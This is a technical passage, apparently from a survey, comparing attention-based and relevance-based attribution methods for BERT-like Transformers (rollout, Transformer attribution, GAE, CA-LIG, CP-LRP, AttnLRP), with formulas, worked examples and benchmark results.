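A class-agnostic map can be useful when the question doesn't involve a choice between classes. It can show that a classifier draws on a page header or a website name that it should ignore, whichever class that text supports. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly interprets maps from methods that modify the backward pass as representing the input information that the network used for its decision, rather than as scores for the inputs. On that reading, similar maps for two classes are not necessarily a mistake.

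Such maps can also rank inputs well when only the predicted class matters. Jia and colleagues compared methods on networks that sorted images of semiconductor wafers into nine classes. On a deletion test, where lower is better, rollout scored .211 on a small vision Transformer, while Grad-CAM scored between .432 and .525 on three other networks. However, because the methods were tested on different models, the gap may partly reflect the models. The order also reversed when they blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero.

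*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to questions that the method was not designed to answer. PyHealth's documentation risks this when it lists rollout as a way to understand which medical codes "drove a particular prediction". Rollout can show which codes received attention, but a code that lowered the predicted risk can score as high as one that raised it. A doctor who reads the top codes as reasons for a high-risk prediction could get some of them backwards. Rollout also gives only one list of words for a text with several correct labels, so readers can't tell from it which words support which label.

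A class-agnostic map is probably most misleading when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the reviewer of "superb acting, dull plot" gave the film a bad rating, but BERT predicted "positive", and rollout gives "superb" and "dull" the highest scores. BERT may have counted "dull" against the positive class but found "superb" slightly stronger, which is a close call on a mixed review. Or it may have wrongly learned that "dull" is a positive word, an error that could affect thousands of other reviews. The rollout map is the same in both cases. A signed map for the positive logit minus the negative one would distinguish them, provided the method is faithful, because "dull" would have a negative score in the first case and a positive score in the second.

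## Adding gradients and relevance to rollout

Rollout covers all of BERT's layers but isn't specific to a target class. Grad-CAM is class-specific but uses only the last layer's attention. Positive-only LRP runs through the whole network but returns almost the same map for every class. Chefer and colleagues combined the three in a method they later called Transformer attribution. It multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but builds them from gradients and relevance instead of attention weights.

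### The formula beside rollout's

Transformer attribution needs a forward pass and two backward passes from the target class $t$, one for gradients and one for LRP. For head $h$ in layer $l$, these give the gradient $\nabla A^{(l,h)} = \partial z_t/\partial A^{(l,h)}$ and the relevance $R^{(l,h)}$ of every attention weight. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, averages over the $H$ heads and adds the identity matrix:

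$$\text{Rollout:}\quad I + \frac1H\sum_h A^{(l,h)}$$

$$\text{Transformer attribution:}\quad I + \frac1H\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot R^{(l,h)}\big)^+$$

Both methods then multiply the matrices with the top layer on the left, take the [CLS] row, and drop the special tokens. The version of rollout shown here omits the halving, which changes only the scale of the result.

In rollout, every row of averaged attention sums to one, so attention and the identity have equal weight. In Transformer attribution, their relative weight depends on the size of the gradients and relevances. A layer's total relevance is one, and LRP spreads it over 12 heads and every pair of tokens, so the entries are usually tiny.

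This affects what the multiplication does. Take [CLS], "not" and "good" again, with two layers. Suppose that, before the identity is added, the [CLS] row of layer 2 is (0, .01, .10) and the rows of layer 1 are (0, .03, .02), (0, 0, .01) and (0, .05, 0). The scores are

$$(1,\ .01,\ .10)\begin{pmatrix}1 & .03 & .02\\ 0 & 1 & .01\\ 0 & .05 & 1\end{pmatrix} \approx (1,\ .045,\ .120).$$

Adding the two layers' [CLS] rows would give "not" .04 and "good" .12. Multiplying adds .005 to the score for "not", which also reaches [CLS] through the position of "good", and almost nothing else. If all the entries were ten times as large, the scores would be .9 for "not" and 1.21 for "good", and more than half of the score for "not" would come from that indirect path.

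The map therefore depends on the scale of the gradients. Explaining a probability instead of a logit can make them a thousand times smaller when the prediction is confident. In a two-class model whose logits are opposites, this doesn't change how Gradient×Input ranks the tokens in a text, but it can change the ranking in this method. Chefer and colleagues describe the classifier's output as probabilities, so it is worth checking whether an implementation uses probabilities or logits.

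### Restoring conservation

Chefer and colleagues also apply their rescaling for residual additions to matrix products, where the total relevance would otherwise double because each factor receives the full total. The rescaling halves the relevance of both factors. For the attention head with weights .75 and .25 and values 4 and −4, the relevances of 3 and −1 become 1.5 and −0.5 for both the weights and the values. AttnLRP later derived the same split from the Shapley value. The two methods differ at the softmax, where AttnLRP has its own rule.

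The rescaling is less effective at residual additions. Chefer and colleagues prove that it keeps each part's total relevance between zero and the total before the split (if that is positive), but this doesn't limit individual entries. Suppose $u = (100, -99)$ and $v = (-99, 100)$, so both entries of the sum are 1, and suppose both entries have a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives $u$ relevances of 100 and −99, and $v$ relevances of −99 and 100. Both parts have a total of 1, so the rescaling changes nothing. The rescaling therefore cannot rule out the numerical instability that Chefer and colleagues found at these connections.

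### One map for each class

Positive-only relevance barely changes with the class, so most of the class information must come from the gradients. If a two-class BERT has exactly opposite logits, every attention gradient changes sign when the target class changes. If an attention weight's relevance stays the same, the weight then counts towards only one of the two classes. A token can still score high for both classes, because the method removes negative products before averaging the heads, as Grad-SAM also does.

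On ImageNet, explaining the true class instead of the predicted class raised the method's score for removing the least relevant pixels first from 54.16 to 55.04. It lowered the score for removing the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better, from 17.03 to 16.04. These improvements are nearly twice as large as Grad-CAM's. Rollout, which is class-agnostic, scored only about one point worse when the least relevant pixels were removed first and the predicted class was explained, a smaller gap than the method's class-specific maps might suggest.

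Chefer and colleagues apply their method to BERT and show maps of individual film reviews, with support for both classes. In one review, the tokenizer splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces support opposite classes. This looks odd to a reader, but it may be faithful to the model, which receives the word in two pieces.

### How much multiplying across layers adds

Chefer and colleagues also removed parts of the method and repeated the image tests for the predicted class. The last column of the table gives the percentage of pixels that the map correctly assigns to the object or the background, on 4,276 images with marked outlines.

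| Version | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 79.70 |
| Attention weights instead of gradients | 52.88 | 18.23 | 77.66 |
| Last layer only | 52.43 | 18.01 | 78.32 |
| Layer 2 only | 37.42 | 27.33 | 60.30 |

Combining gradients with relevance in the last layer alone achieves 80% and 86% of the full method's improvement over raw attention from that layer, which scores 45.55 and 23.99 on the two removal tests. However, rollout scores 53.10 on the first test, which is better than the last-layer version, so the method needs the other layers to beat rollout there.

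Multiplying across layers therefore seems useful, but less important than choosing a better matrix to multiply. The one or two points it adds may come mostly from including the other layers rather than from multiplying them, since the product is close to a sum when the entries are small. A comparison with a plain sum would settle this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

These results are from an image model. Earlier layers could matter more in BERT if [CLS] picks up information about a word in those layers and doesn't attend to that word again in the last layer.

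### Leaving out LRP

LRP needs its own backward rule for every kind of layer, which makes Transformer attribution laborious to implement. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself:

$$I + \frac1H\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot A^{(l,h)}\big)^+.$$

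Later papers call this method GAE. It also has rules for models in which text and images attend to each other, but for an encoder like BERT the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

As with Grad-CAM, the gradient of an attention weight is $u_i\cdot V_j$, the gradient at the head's output times token $j$'s value vector. Multiplying by the weight gives

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = u_i\cdot(A_{ij}V_j),$$

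which estimates how much the value vector that token $j$ sends to position $i$ changes the logit. GAE thus includes the value vectors that rollout leaves out. The relevance of an attention weight already depends on the value vector too, so Transformer attribution counts it twice, which may be why dropping LRP does so little harm.

Attention weights are never negative, so GAE's matrix for a layer is the same as Grad-SAM's, except that GAE adds the identity matrix. Grad-SAM averages the matrices across layers and includes attention from every position, while GAE multiplies them and reads the [CLS] row.

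Chefer and colleagues tested GAE on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. They removed words from 10,000 questions, left the images intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 32.05 | 39.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.99 | 34.14 |
| Raw attention | 38.32 | 32.56 |
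| Partial LRP | 45.15 | 24.22 |
| Transformer attribution | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| GAE | 48.70 | 21.61 |

GAE and Transformer attribution perform almost equally well. On the ImageNet class-swap test, GAE scored 54.61 for the predicted class and 55.67 for the true class when the least relevant pixels were removed first, and 17.32 and 16.72 when the most relevant were removed first. It did slightly better than Transformer attribution with one removal order and slightly worse with the other. These results support Chefer and colleagues' recommendation to leave LRP out.

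Leaving out the identity matrix is much more damaging. Without it, both removal orders scored 41.72 on the LXMERT questions, so the ranking was no longer useful. Multiplying several matrices of very small numbers probably produced values too close to zero to rank.

A Hugging Face demonstration page applies GAE to sentiment classification and shows separate maps for the positive and negative classes. According to the page, users should treat such maps as initial hypotheses, because even the best attribution methods often give conflicting results.

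### Choosing which heads count

Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, keep the attention weights but do not average the heads equally. They compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit and weight each head in proportion to the total size of its gradients, measured by absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). They then run rollout with the weighted heads.

The GMAR experiments used ViT-Large, an image Transformer, fine-tuned on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, and compared GMAR with rollout and Grad-CAM. The L2 version of GMAR beat rollout on all four measures. On the insertion test, where higher is better, it scored 12.16, compared with 11.97 for rollout and 10.75 for Grad-CAM. On deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM was best with 10.09, ahead of GMAR with 10.64 and rollout with 12.17. The experiments did not include Transformer attribution or GAE, so it is hard to say whether weighting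 whole heads has any advantage over weighting each attention entry.

GMAR also discards the sign of the gradients, so on a two-class BERT with opposite logits, both classes would get the same head weights and the same maps. The published algorithm adds the identity *after* each multiplication instead of to the attention matrix beforehand, which leaves out many of the paths that skip a layer.

In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) remove all heads from Transformer attribution's LRP pass except those that tend to follow certain grammatical relations, such as a verb and its object, or that attend to a fixed relative position at least 80% of the time. On BERT-base and SST-2, masking the tokens this method ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by .438 on average, compared with .423 for GAE.

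However, keeping the same number of random heads gave .432, with a standard deviation of .005, so the heads' functions seem to matter little. As Song and colleagues restored the removed heads, the results approached GAE's. With all heads restored, their formula is the same as Transformer attribution's, so this is indirect evidence that LRP adds little on BERT either.

### What the scores no longer show

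Removing negative products hides opposing evidence. If "dull" lowers the positive logit through every head, it scores zero in the positive map, the same as an irrelevant comma. With two classes, one can run the method again for "negative" and compare the maps, but with many classes, a word that counts against "business" may not support any particular alternative, so it may not stand out in any map.

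The scores are also no longer shares of the logit. LRP keeps the total relevance fixed, but multiplying the relevances by gradients and removing the negative products changes that total. A score of .12 for "superb" doesn't mean that the word contributed .12 to a positive logit of 1.2, and the same score may mean something different in another review. The scores can still be useful for ranking tokens.

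Chefer and Wolf have since co-authored *Revisiting LRP* with Bakish and others, returning to a purer form of LRP. The paper describes Transformer attribution as a hybrid that was a breakthrough in its time, but builds on AttnLRP, which it describes as the state of the art.

### Keeping the negative values: CA-LIG

Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG), introduced in *Explainable AI*, tries to keep both supporting and opposing evidence. At every layer, it computes Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline to the actual token vectors, sums the entries for each token and normalises the results. It then multiplies each token's score $\tilde r_j^{(l)}$ by the attention gradients:

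$$I_{ij} + \frac1H\sum_h \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\;\tilde r_j^{(l)}.$$

CA-LIG normalises the rows, then multiplies the matrices across layers without removing negative values. The full formula has a parameter $\lambda$ that can mix in the token scores without the gradients, but all the experiments use $\lambda = 1$, which gives the version above.

Multiplying a signed token score by a signed attention gradient can hide whether a token supports the target class. Suppose the target is "positive", and "dull" has a token score of −.5 and an attention gradient of −.4, because attending to it more would lower the positive logit. The product is +.2, the same as for "superb" with a score of .5 and a gradient of .4. If the target changes to "negative" and the logits are exact opposites, both factors change sign and the product stays the same. A two-class BERT would then get the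 same CA-LIG map for both classes, even though the scores and gradients are class-specific. A negative entry would mean that the score and gradient have opposite signs, not that the token counts against the class.

The text experiments used BERT on IMDB reviews and 20 Newsgroups, and two multilingual models on Amharic hate speech. The baselines were Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, rollout and last-layer attention. In the quantitative evaluation of BERT, CA-LIG matched the passages people had marked in film reviews better than these baselines did, which is evidence of plausibility.

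The faithfulness scores come from an image model, where the baselines also included Transformer attribution. CA-LIG scored .617 on insertion, compared with .567 for Transformer attribution, and .215 on deletion, compared with .237. The tests used explanations of the predicted class only, so they would not show whether the map changes with the target. With 50 steps for each of BERT-base's 12 layers, CA-LIG needs about 600 forward and backward passes per explanation, while GAE needs one of each.

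## How the methods score when tested on BERT and similar encoders

Many of the scores so far come from image models, but researchers have also tested these methods on BERT and similar text encoders. Some studies compare the high-scoring tokens with passages that people marked, and others remove tokens and measure how the output changes. Others check agreement with leave-one-out scores or use tasks where one known word should decide the answer. The LRP rules designed for Transformers beat rollout in every study that compares them on text, but most other rankings depend on the test.

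### Agreement with human markings

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the film reviews in the ERASER collection, with 1,600 reviews for training and 200 for the final test. They used each method to score the tokens in each test review for the correct class. They then selected the 10 highest-scoring tokens, then 20, and so on up to 80, and used token-F1 to compare each selection with the passages that annotators had marked. Transformer attribution consistently beat rollout, raw attention, Grad-CAM, full LRP and partial LRP. They reported the results only as curves, so the exact size of its lead is hard to determine.

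Every method's F1 score rose as more tokens were selected, but this would happen even with a perfect method. Suppose annotators marked 100 tokens in a review. If a method selects 10 tokens and all are among those marked, precision is 1 but recall is .1, so F1 is .18. If it selects 80 and all are correct, F1 is .89. The scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing methods at the same selection size.

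The annotators tended to mark whole sentences, which also affects the ranking. If they marked "the plot is dull but the acting is superb" as a reason for a positive label, a method that highlights both adjectives gets two hits, while a class-specific method that highlights only "superb" gets one. Chefer and colleagues suspect that partial LRP benefits from ignoring the class in this way. Tests that explain the correct class rather than the predicted one favour class-specific methods when BERT is wrong, as in the Grad-SAM test on AG News.

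Lu and Ma compared each method's token rankings with GPT-4's on SST-2 and on SNIPS, a dataset of short commands sorted into seven intents. Two of the methods, Shapley values and LIME, alter the input many times. Shapley values average a token's effect over the possible orders of adding tokens, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. All the methods agreed only weakly with GPT-4 over the full rankings.

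Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, which Lu and Ma describe as significant overlap. But the texts they used for BERT average only about 7.4 words. Two random selections of four words from a text of that length would share about 54% of their words, so the overlap is not far above chance.

### Deleting words from BERT's input

Wu and Ong fine-tuned a separate BERT-base model on each of four sentiment datasets: film reviews from SST-5 and IMDB, tweets from SemEval, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. The models' accuracy ranged from 57% on SST-5, which has five classes, to 89% on IMDB. Wu and Ong took texts that each model had classified correctly, deleted words in order from most to least relevant, and tracked how quickly accuracy fell.

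Deleting words according to their gradient saliency, Gradient×Input or LRP scores lowered accuracy at similar rates. Layerwise attention tracing did little better than deleting words at random. Like rollout, it passes a score down through the attention weights of every layer, but it leaves out the residual connections. The result therefore doesn't apply directly to rollout, though adding the residual connections might not have helped much. In the GlobEnc experiments on SST-2, weighting attention and the residual connection equally made attention weights agree less with gradient scores.

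The three-way tie is also weak evidence about newer versions of LRP. Wu and Ong used the alpha-beta rule, approximated the attention layers with a Taylor expansion, and summed absolute relevance values. They also took the length of the Gradient×Input vector instead of summing its entries. All their scores are therefore unsigned, and the two gradient methods ranked nearly the same words highest. On SST-5, the top five words for both included "mess", "disturbing", "slick" and "fine", while the top five for attention tracing included "in".

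They also retrained each model from a different random start and correlated the old and new scores. The correlations on SST-5 were .91 for both gradient methods, .89 for LRP and .85 for attention tracing. On Yelp they were .83 for gradient saliency, .86 for Gradient×Input, .79 for LRP and .73 for attention tracing. Attention tracing can thus give fairly reproducible scores even though deleting its top words works little better than chance, so stability between training runs, though useful, is not evidence of faithfulness.

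### Adding words back, and removing the least relevant

Ali and colleagues ran two perturbation tests on seven text datasets. The adding test starts with a text of only "unknown" tokens and restores the real tokens, most relevant first. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. The removing test replaces tokens with "unknown", starting with those that have the smallest absolute scores, and measures the squared change in the logits, so lower is better.

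They took the tokenizer and embeddings from BERT models and then trained a Transformer, rather than fine-tuning BERT in the usual way. Their model reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2, while the BERT-base that Lu and Ma fine-tuned reached 90.5%. This gap suggests that the layers above the embeddings did not have BERT's pretrained weights, so the results apply less directly to BERT.

| Method | SST-2, adding | IMDB, adding | SST-2, removing | IMDB, removing |
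|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Last-layer attention | .712 | .708 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Rollout | .713 | .738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| GAE | .821 | .872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient×Input | .847 | .920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| The same, attention weights frozen | .855 | .911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| The same, LayerNorm frozen | .907 | .935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| CP-LRP (both frozen) | .908 | .939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

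CP-LRP had the best score on both tests for all seven text datasets, which included SST-2, IMDB, two sets of dialogue, and sets covering emotions, hate speech and sentiment in tweets. In the test that adds tokens, rollout did barely better than last-layer attention on SST-2 but clearly better on IMDB.

Nearly all of CP-LRP's improvement over Gradient×Input on the adding test comes from freezing LayerNorm's standard deviation, as the rows between the two methods show. Freezing the attention weights alone gains less than .01 on SST-2 and loses about .01 on IMDB. On the removing test, freezing the attention weights helps on both datasets, but it adds little on IMDB once LayerNorm is frozen too. The study is therefore strong evidence for the LayerNorm rule, which AttnLRP shares, and much weaker evidence for treating attention weights as constants. It predates AttnLRP, so it doesn't compare AttnLRP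 with CP-LRP.

Signed scores have an advantage on the adding test. For "superb acting, dull plot", signed scores for the "positive" class rank "superb" first and "dull" last, so the positive probability can stay high until almost every word has been restored. Rollout's scores are unsigned, so it may rank "dull" second. The removing test uses absolute values, so signed scores lose this advantage there.

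On a scale where random order scores 0% and CP-LRP scores 100%, rollout scores 20% on SST-2 when tokens are added and 64% when they are removed. Gradient×Input, which has signs, scores 75% and 78%. Much of rollout's deficit on the adding test may therefore arise because its unsigned scores can't separate supporting words from opposing ones. The two tests also measure opposite ends of the ranking, so signs may not explain the whole difference.

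### When GPT-4 outscores the attribution methods

Lu and Ma measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on 20 Newsgroups, where the model sorts messages into 20 topics. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better.

| Source of the ranking | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, sufficiency | RoBERTa, comprehensiveness | RoBERTa, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | .887 | −.057 | .839 | −.087 |
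| LIME | .688 | .136 | .572 | .252 |
| GPT-4 | .585 | .307 | .575 | .337 |
| Raw attention | .435 | .419 | .202 | .628 |
| Gradient×Input | .268 | .560 | .232 | .516 |
| Integrated Gradients | .216 | .613 | .224 | .522 |
| Rollout | .133 | .682 | .122 | .645 |

Rollout came last on every measure for both models. The samples were small, with 89 texts averaging 24 words for BERT and 78 averaging 29 words for RoBERTa. They included only texts whose words the tokenizer doesn't split. The study didn't include LRP or Grad-CAM.

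Most surprisingly, the words GPT-4 chose affected BERT's prediction more than those chosen by any gradient or attention method, even though GPT-4 saw only each text and its topic, not BERT's weights or internal vectors. Lu and Ma take this as a sign that faithfulness and plausibility can go together. Alternatively, the test may be easy to pass by naming words typical of the topic, since a reasonably accurate classifier usually depends on such words. Either way, a method that uses the model's internals should beat a guess made without them, and rollout, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients did not.

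Shapley values have a built-in advantage in this test because both they and the test measure how the output changes when tokens are missing. This similarity explains part of their large lead over gradient methods, though it doesn't make them unfaithful.

The studies also remove tokens in different ways. Wu and Ong delete the word, which shifts every later word to a new position. Ali et al. replace it with an "unknown" token and Lu and Ma replace it with padding, which keeps the positions but leaves something for BERT to process. You et al. hide the token with the attention mask, so that other positions cannot attend to it. None of these produces a normal review, so an attribution method could score higher because its top tokens happen to be the ones whose absence disrupts BERT most. But each study alters the text in the same way for every method, so comparisons within a study are safer than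 comparisons of raw scores between studies.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. fine-tuned BERT-base on SST and IMDB and computed leave-one-out scores by hiding one token at a time and recording the change in the predicted logit. For each text, they measured the Pearson correlation between these scores and each method's scores, then averaged the correlations over the dataset. They also ran a perturbation test, which removes tokens in order of relevance. The test measures a gap, defined as the average logit when the least relevant tokens are removed first minus the average when the most relevant are removed first. A larger gap is better, and a random order should give a gap near zero.

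| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −.05 | 0.12 | .00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | .08 | 0.35 | .04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | .22 | 0.83 | .25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | .52 | 0.79 | .26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the logit averages .05 for AttnLRP and .22 for CP-LRP (lower is better). When the least relevant are removed first, it averages .88 and 1.00 respectively (higher is better). So AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens that the prediction depends on, while CP-LRP is better at finding those that can be removed with little effect. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out are almost equal, and CP-LRP has the larger gap.

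The first row of the table is a reason not to treat leave-one-out scores as the correct answer. Ranking tokens by these scores gives a gap of 3.14 on IMDB, less than half the gap for either LRP method. Leave-one-out underrates redundant tokens, and reviewers often repeat their verdict in long reviews. You et al. suggest that IMDB's longer texts contain more correlated features, which would also help explain why neither LRP method scores above .26 there.

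The correlation of .52 is good evidence that CP-LRP predicts the effect of removing a single token from a short text, but it doesn't show that CP-LRP is better at finding a group of tokens that together determine the prediction.

The gaps between methods probably also depend on whether their scores are signed. On IMDB, removing the most relevant tokens first gives an average logit of −3.02 for CP-LRP, compared with 1.38 for rollout. A signed ranking removes supporting words first and leaves the opposing ones, which can push the model towards the other class. Rollout's scores are unsigned, so it removes both kinds of word together.

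You et al. also switched individual layers from AttnLRP's attention rule to CP-LRP's. On SST, switching a single layer improved the correlation most around layers 6 and 10. When they switched layers cumulatively from the input upwards, the correlation began to rise steeply at layer 6. Some middle and later layers have flatter attention, which is consistent with the concern that a linear approximation of the softmax fails when the raw scores are large but similar. AttnLRP's rule could be the better choice in earlier layers, so an explanation could use it there and CP-LRP's rule in the upper layers, but the best place to switch may depend on the dataset.

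On IMDB, Integrated Gradients did worse than would be expected of a random order. Its baseline may be partly responsible, and so may the rescaling that You et al. used to make each map's scores sum to one. This rescaling flips the sign of every score in a map whose total is negative. It can't flip the signs of rollout's scores, because they are never negative.

### Tests with a known answer

Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement, as in "the key to the cabinets is", to check whether a method attributes the model's choice of verb form to the subject. They collected about 29,000 real sentences and found each verb's subject with an automatic parser. They then applied each method to the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. They scored only the sentences the model got right.

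Each cell gives the result for BERT-base and then for BERT-large, which has 24 layers. "LRP" here means CP-LRP with the $f(z)/z$ treatment of activation functions.

| Method | Subject in top two tokens | Mean reciprocal rank | Share of positive relevance on subject | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | .688 / .560 | .637 / .521 | .208 / .187 | .339 / .408 |
| AttnLRP | .775 / .641 | .705 / .580 | .260 / .224 | .376 / .383 |
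| Gradient saliency | .775 / .555 | .718 / .551 | .245 / .177 | .041 / .041 |
| Gradient×Input | .292 / .212 | .316 / .249 | .095 / .077 | .497 / .513 |
| Random scores | .080 | .149 | .040 | .500 |

The reciprocal rank is 1 if a subject token has the highest score, 1/2 if the highest-scoring subject token comes second, and so on. On BERT-base, AttnLRP and plain gradient saliency are about equally good at finding the subject. On BERT-large, AttnLRP leads on all three measures of the subject's rank or share.

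The last column uses a measure that fails. A token counts as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. Gradient saliency is never negative, so it gets only the subject tokens right, and these make up roughly 4% of the text. A map that gave every token a score of zero would get the other 96% right and beat every method in the table. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption about signs is inadequate, and the other columns are more informative.

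Gradient×Input beats random scores but, surprisingly, finds the subject far less often than the gradient alone. LayerNorm is a likely cause, since it distorts Gradient×Input at each step where it is applied, and BERT-base has 25 such steps and BERT-large has 49. The LRP rule for LayerNorm avoids this distortion.

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP here on both sizes of BERT, the reverse of what the leave-one-out correlation on SST suggests. Verb agreement depends on attention finding the right noun, so crediting queries and keys might help more here than with sentiment, though this possible explanation doesn't easily fit the results for other models. AttnLRP also leads on Llama 3, finding the subject 88% of the time on the one-billion-parameter version against 69% for LRP, but on the small version of GPT-2, LRP leads by 74% to 71%. Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the results differ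 so much between model families.

ALTI-Logit, an extension of ALTI that explains a particular logit, scored highest on GPT-2, at 87%. It has no BERT result because BERT applies LayerNorm after each residual addition, and adapting the method would require a substantial redesign.

The test also assumes that the subject is the only good evidence for the answer. In "the keys that were on the table are", BERT could infer the plural from "were". A faithful map would then highlight "were" and score lower on the test. The sentences require BERT to predict a word rather than classify a text from its [CLS] vector, so the scores don't apply directly to a sentiment classifier.

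This last problem is more serious in question answering. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, applied their DynamicLRP software to RoBERTa-large on 5,844 questions from SQuAD v2. The highest-scoring token was inside the answer that the model chose 97.5% of the time, and inside the correct answer 93.7% of the time. A question-answering model of this kind decides where an answer starts and ends by scoring each position's final vector. Residual connections carry each token's own vector up to that position, so a method that follows them will tend to credit words in the chosen answer even if it handles attention badly. In a [CLS] classifier, the other tokens have no such direct path to the output. The text experiment also included no competing methods, so it is hard to judge whether 97.5% is unusually good.

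### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

CP-LRP beats rollout on all seven text datasets in the study by Ali and colleagues, and CP-LRP and AttnLRP each beat rollout on both datasets in the study by You and colleagues. Those comparisons cover two networks and several measures. Rollout also comes last in the tests by Lu and Ma. The order of other pairs of methods varies between tests.

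| Pair | Result in one direction | Result in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP and AttnLRP | CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out on SST | AttnLRP finds the subject more often on BERT |
| Integrated Gradients and rollout | Integrated Gradients is ahead on 20 Newsgroups | Rollout is ahead on SST and IMDB |
| Gradient×Input and rollout | Gradient×Input is ahead on all seven adding tests | Rollout is ahead on three of seven removing tests |
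| GAE and rollout | GAE is ahead on all seven adding tests | Rollout is ahead on three of seven removing tests |
| Raw attention and Gradient×Input | Raw attention is ahead on BERT, 20 Newsgroups | Gradient×Input is ahead on RoBERTa, same dataset |

Some of the reversals are small. On the dialogue dataset Semaine, rollout scores 1.40 on the removing test and Gradient×Input 1.43, so neither has a real advantage. Others are too large to dismiss. On IMDB, rollout does better than GAE on the removing test (1.04 against 1.63), but GAE is far ahead when tokens are added. GAE sets opposing evidence to zero, so the removing test can discard "dull" along with the commas, even though removing "dull" would change the logits considerably. Rollout may keep the word because it receives high attention weights. This could explain the reversal on mixed reviews, though not every dataset shows the same pattern.

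The conflicting results for Integrated Gradients and rollout are harder to explain. The studies differ in dataset, text length, number of classes and method of removal, and the baseline for Integrated Gradients may differ too. Neither result is a sound basis for a general ranking.

Within this evidence, only the test on human markings includes Grad-CAM, and a plausibility score doesn't measure whether its maps reflect how BERT makes its predictions. Ali and colleagues tested GAE, which keeps a gradient for every attention weight, but not the version of Grad-CAM that averages gradients within each head. In the LXMERT experiments, Grad-CAM scored better than rollout and worse than partial LRP with both removal orders, but LXMERT answers questions about images rather than classifying text.

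Results for related methods don't fill the gap. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which proposes another activation-based method, describes AttCAT as the first adaptation of Grad-CAM to Transformer text classifiers, but AttCAT doesn't average gradients within heads. The paper also mentions TIS, a 2023 adaptation of Score-CAM. TIS groups activations from all layers into clusters and uses the cluster centres to compute relevance.

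### Computing cost

Ali and colleagues timed several methods on SST-2. A prediction took 0.024 seconds but rollout took only 0.0004, so the explanation times evidently leave out the forward pass. The last column in the table adds that time back.

| Method | Time for the explanation | Time including the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.0002 s | 0.024 s |
| Rollout | 0.0004 s | 0.024 s |
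| CP-LRP | 0.012 s | 0.036 s |
| GAE | 0.016 s | 0.040 s |
| Gradient×Input | 0.017 s | 0.041 s |

Rollout is 30 times as fast as CP-LRP if the model's attention matrices are already saved. Otherwise, it takes only about a third less time in total. Rollout also requires storing those matrices. For a 512-token review, BERT-base's 144 matrices contain about 38 million numbers, which take up 150 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision.

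The same timings give a rough estimate of how long methods that run the model repeatedly would take. Leave-one-out on a 25-token sentence needs 25 extra predictions, or about 0.6 seconds. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 50 forward and backward passes, or about two seconds. Running several altered inputs at once would reduce both times. For a 500-token review, leave-one-out needs 500 extra passes, each slower because the text is longer, while CP-LRP still needs only one backward pass.

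Grad-CAM should take less computation than GAE because its backward pass stops at BERT's last layer, but none of these timings include Grad-CAM. AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, like CP-LRP, but does slightly more computation because it also propagates relevance through the queries and keys.

Speed can depend more on the software than on the number of passes. Lee and Millan Arias measured speed and memory on ViT-b-16, an image Transformer that has 12 layers, as BERT-base does. Gradient×Input produced about 60 explanations per second, DynamicLRP 9.7, and an existing AttnLRP toolbox 6.0. The AttnLRP toolbox used the least memory, about 1 gigabyte, compared with 1.6 for DynamicLRP and 2.1 for Gradient×Input. Integrated Gradients exceeded the graphics card's 12 gigabytes, so they could not measure its true speed.

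By these figures, LRP takes six to ten times as long as Gradient×Input, whereas CP-LRP was faster than Gradient×Input in the SST-2 timings. The discrepancy is probably due mainly to implementation, since DynamicLRP and the toolbox compute relevance explicitly, while Ali and colleagues run a modified Gradient×Input. For BERT, where the epsilon rule is the usual choice, that shortcut makes LRP about as fast as computing a gradient.
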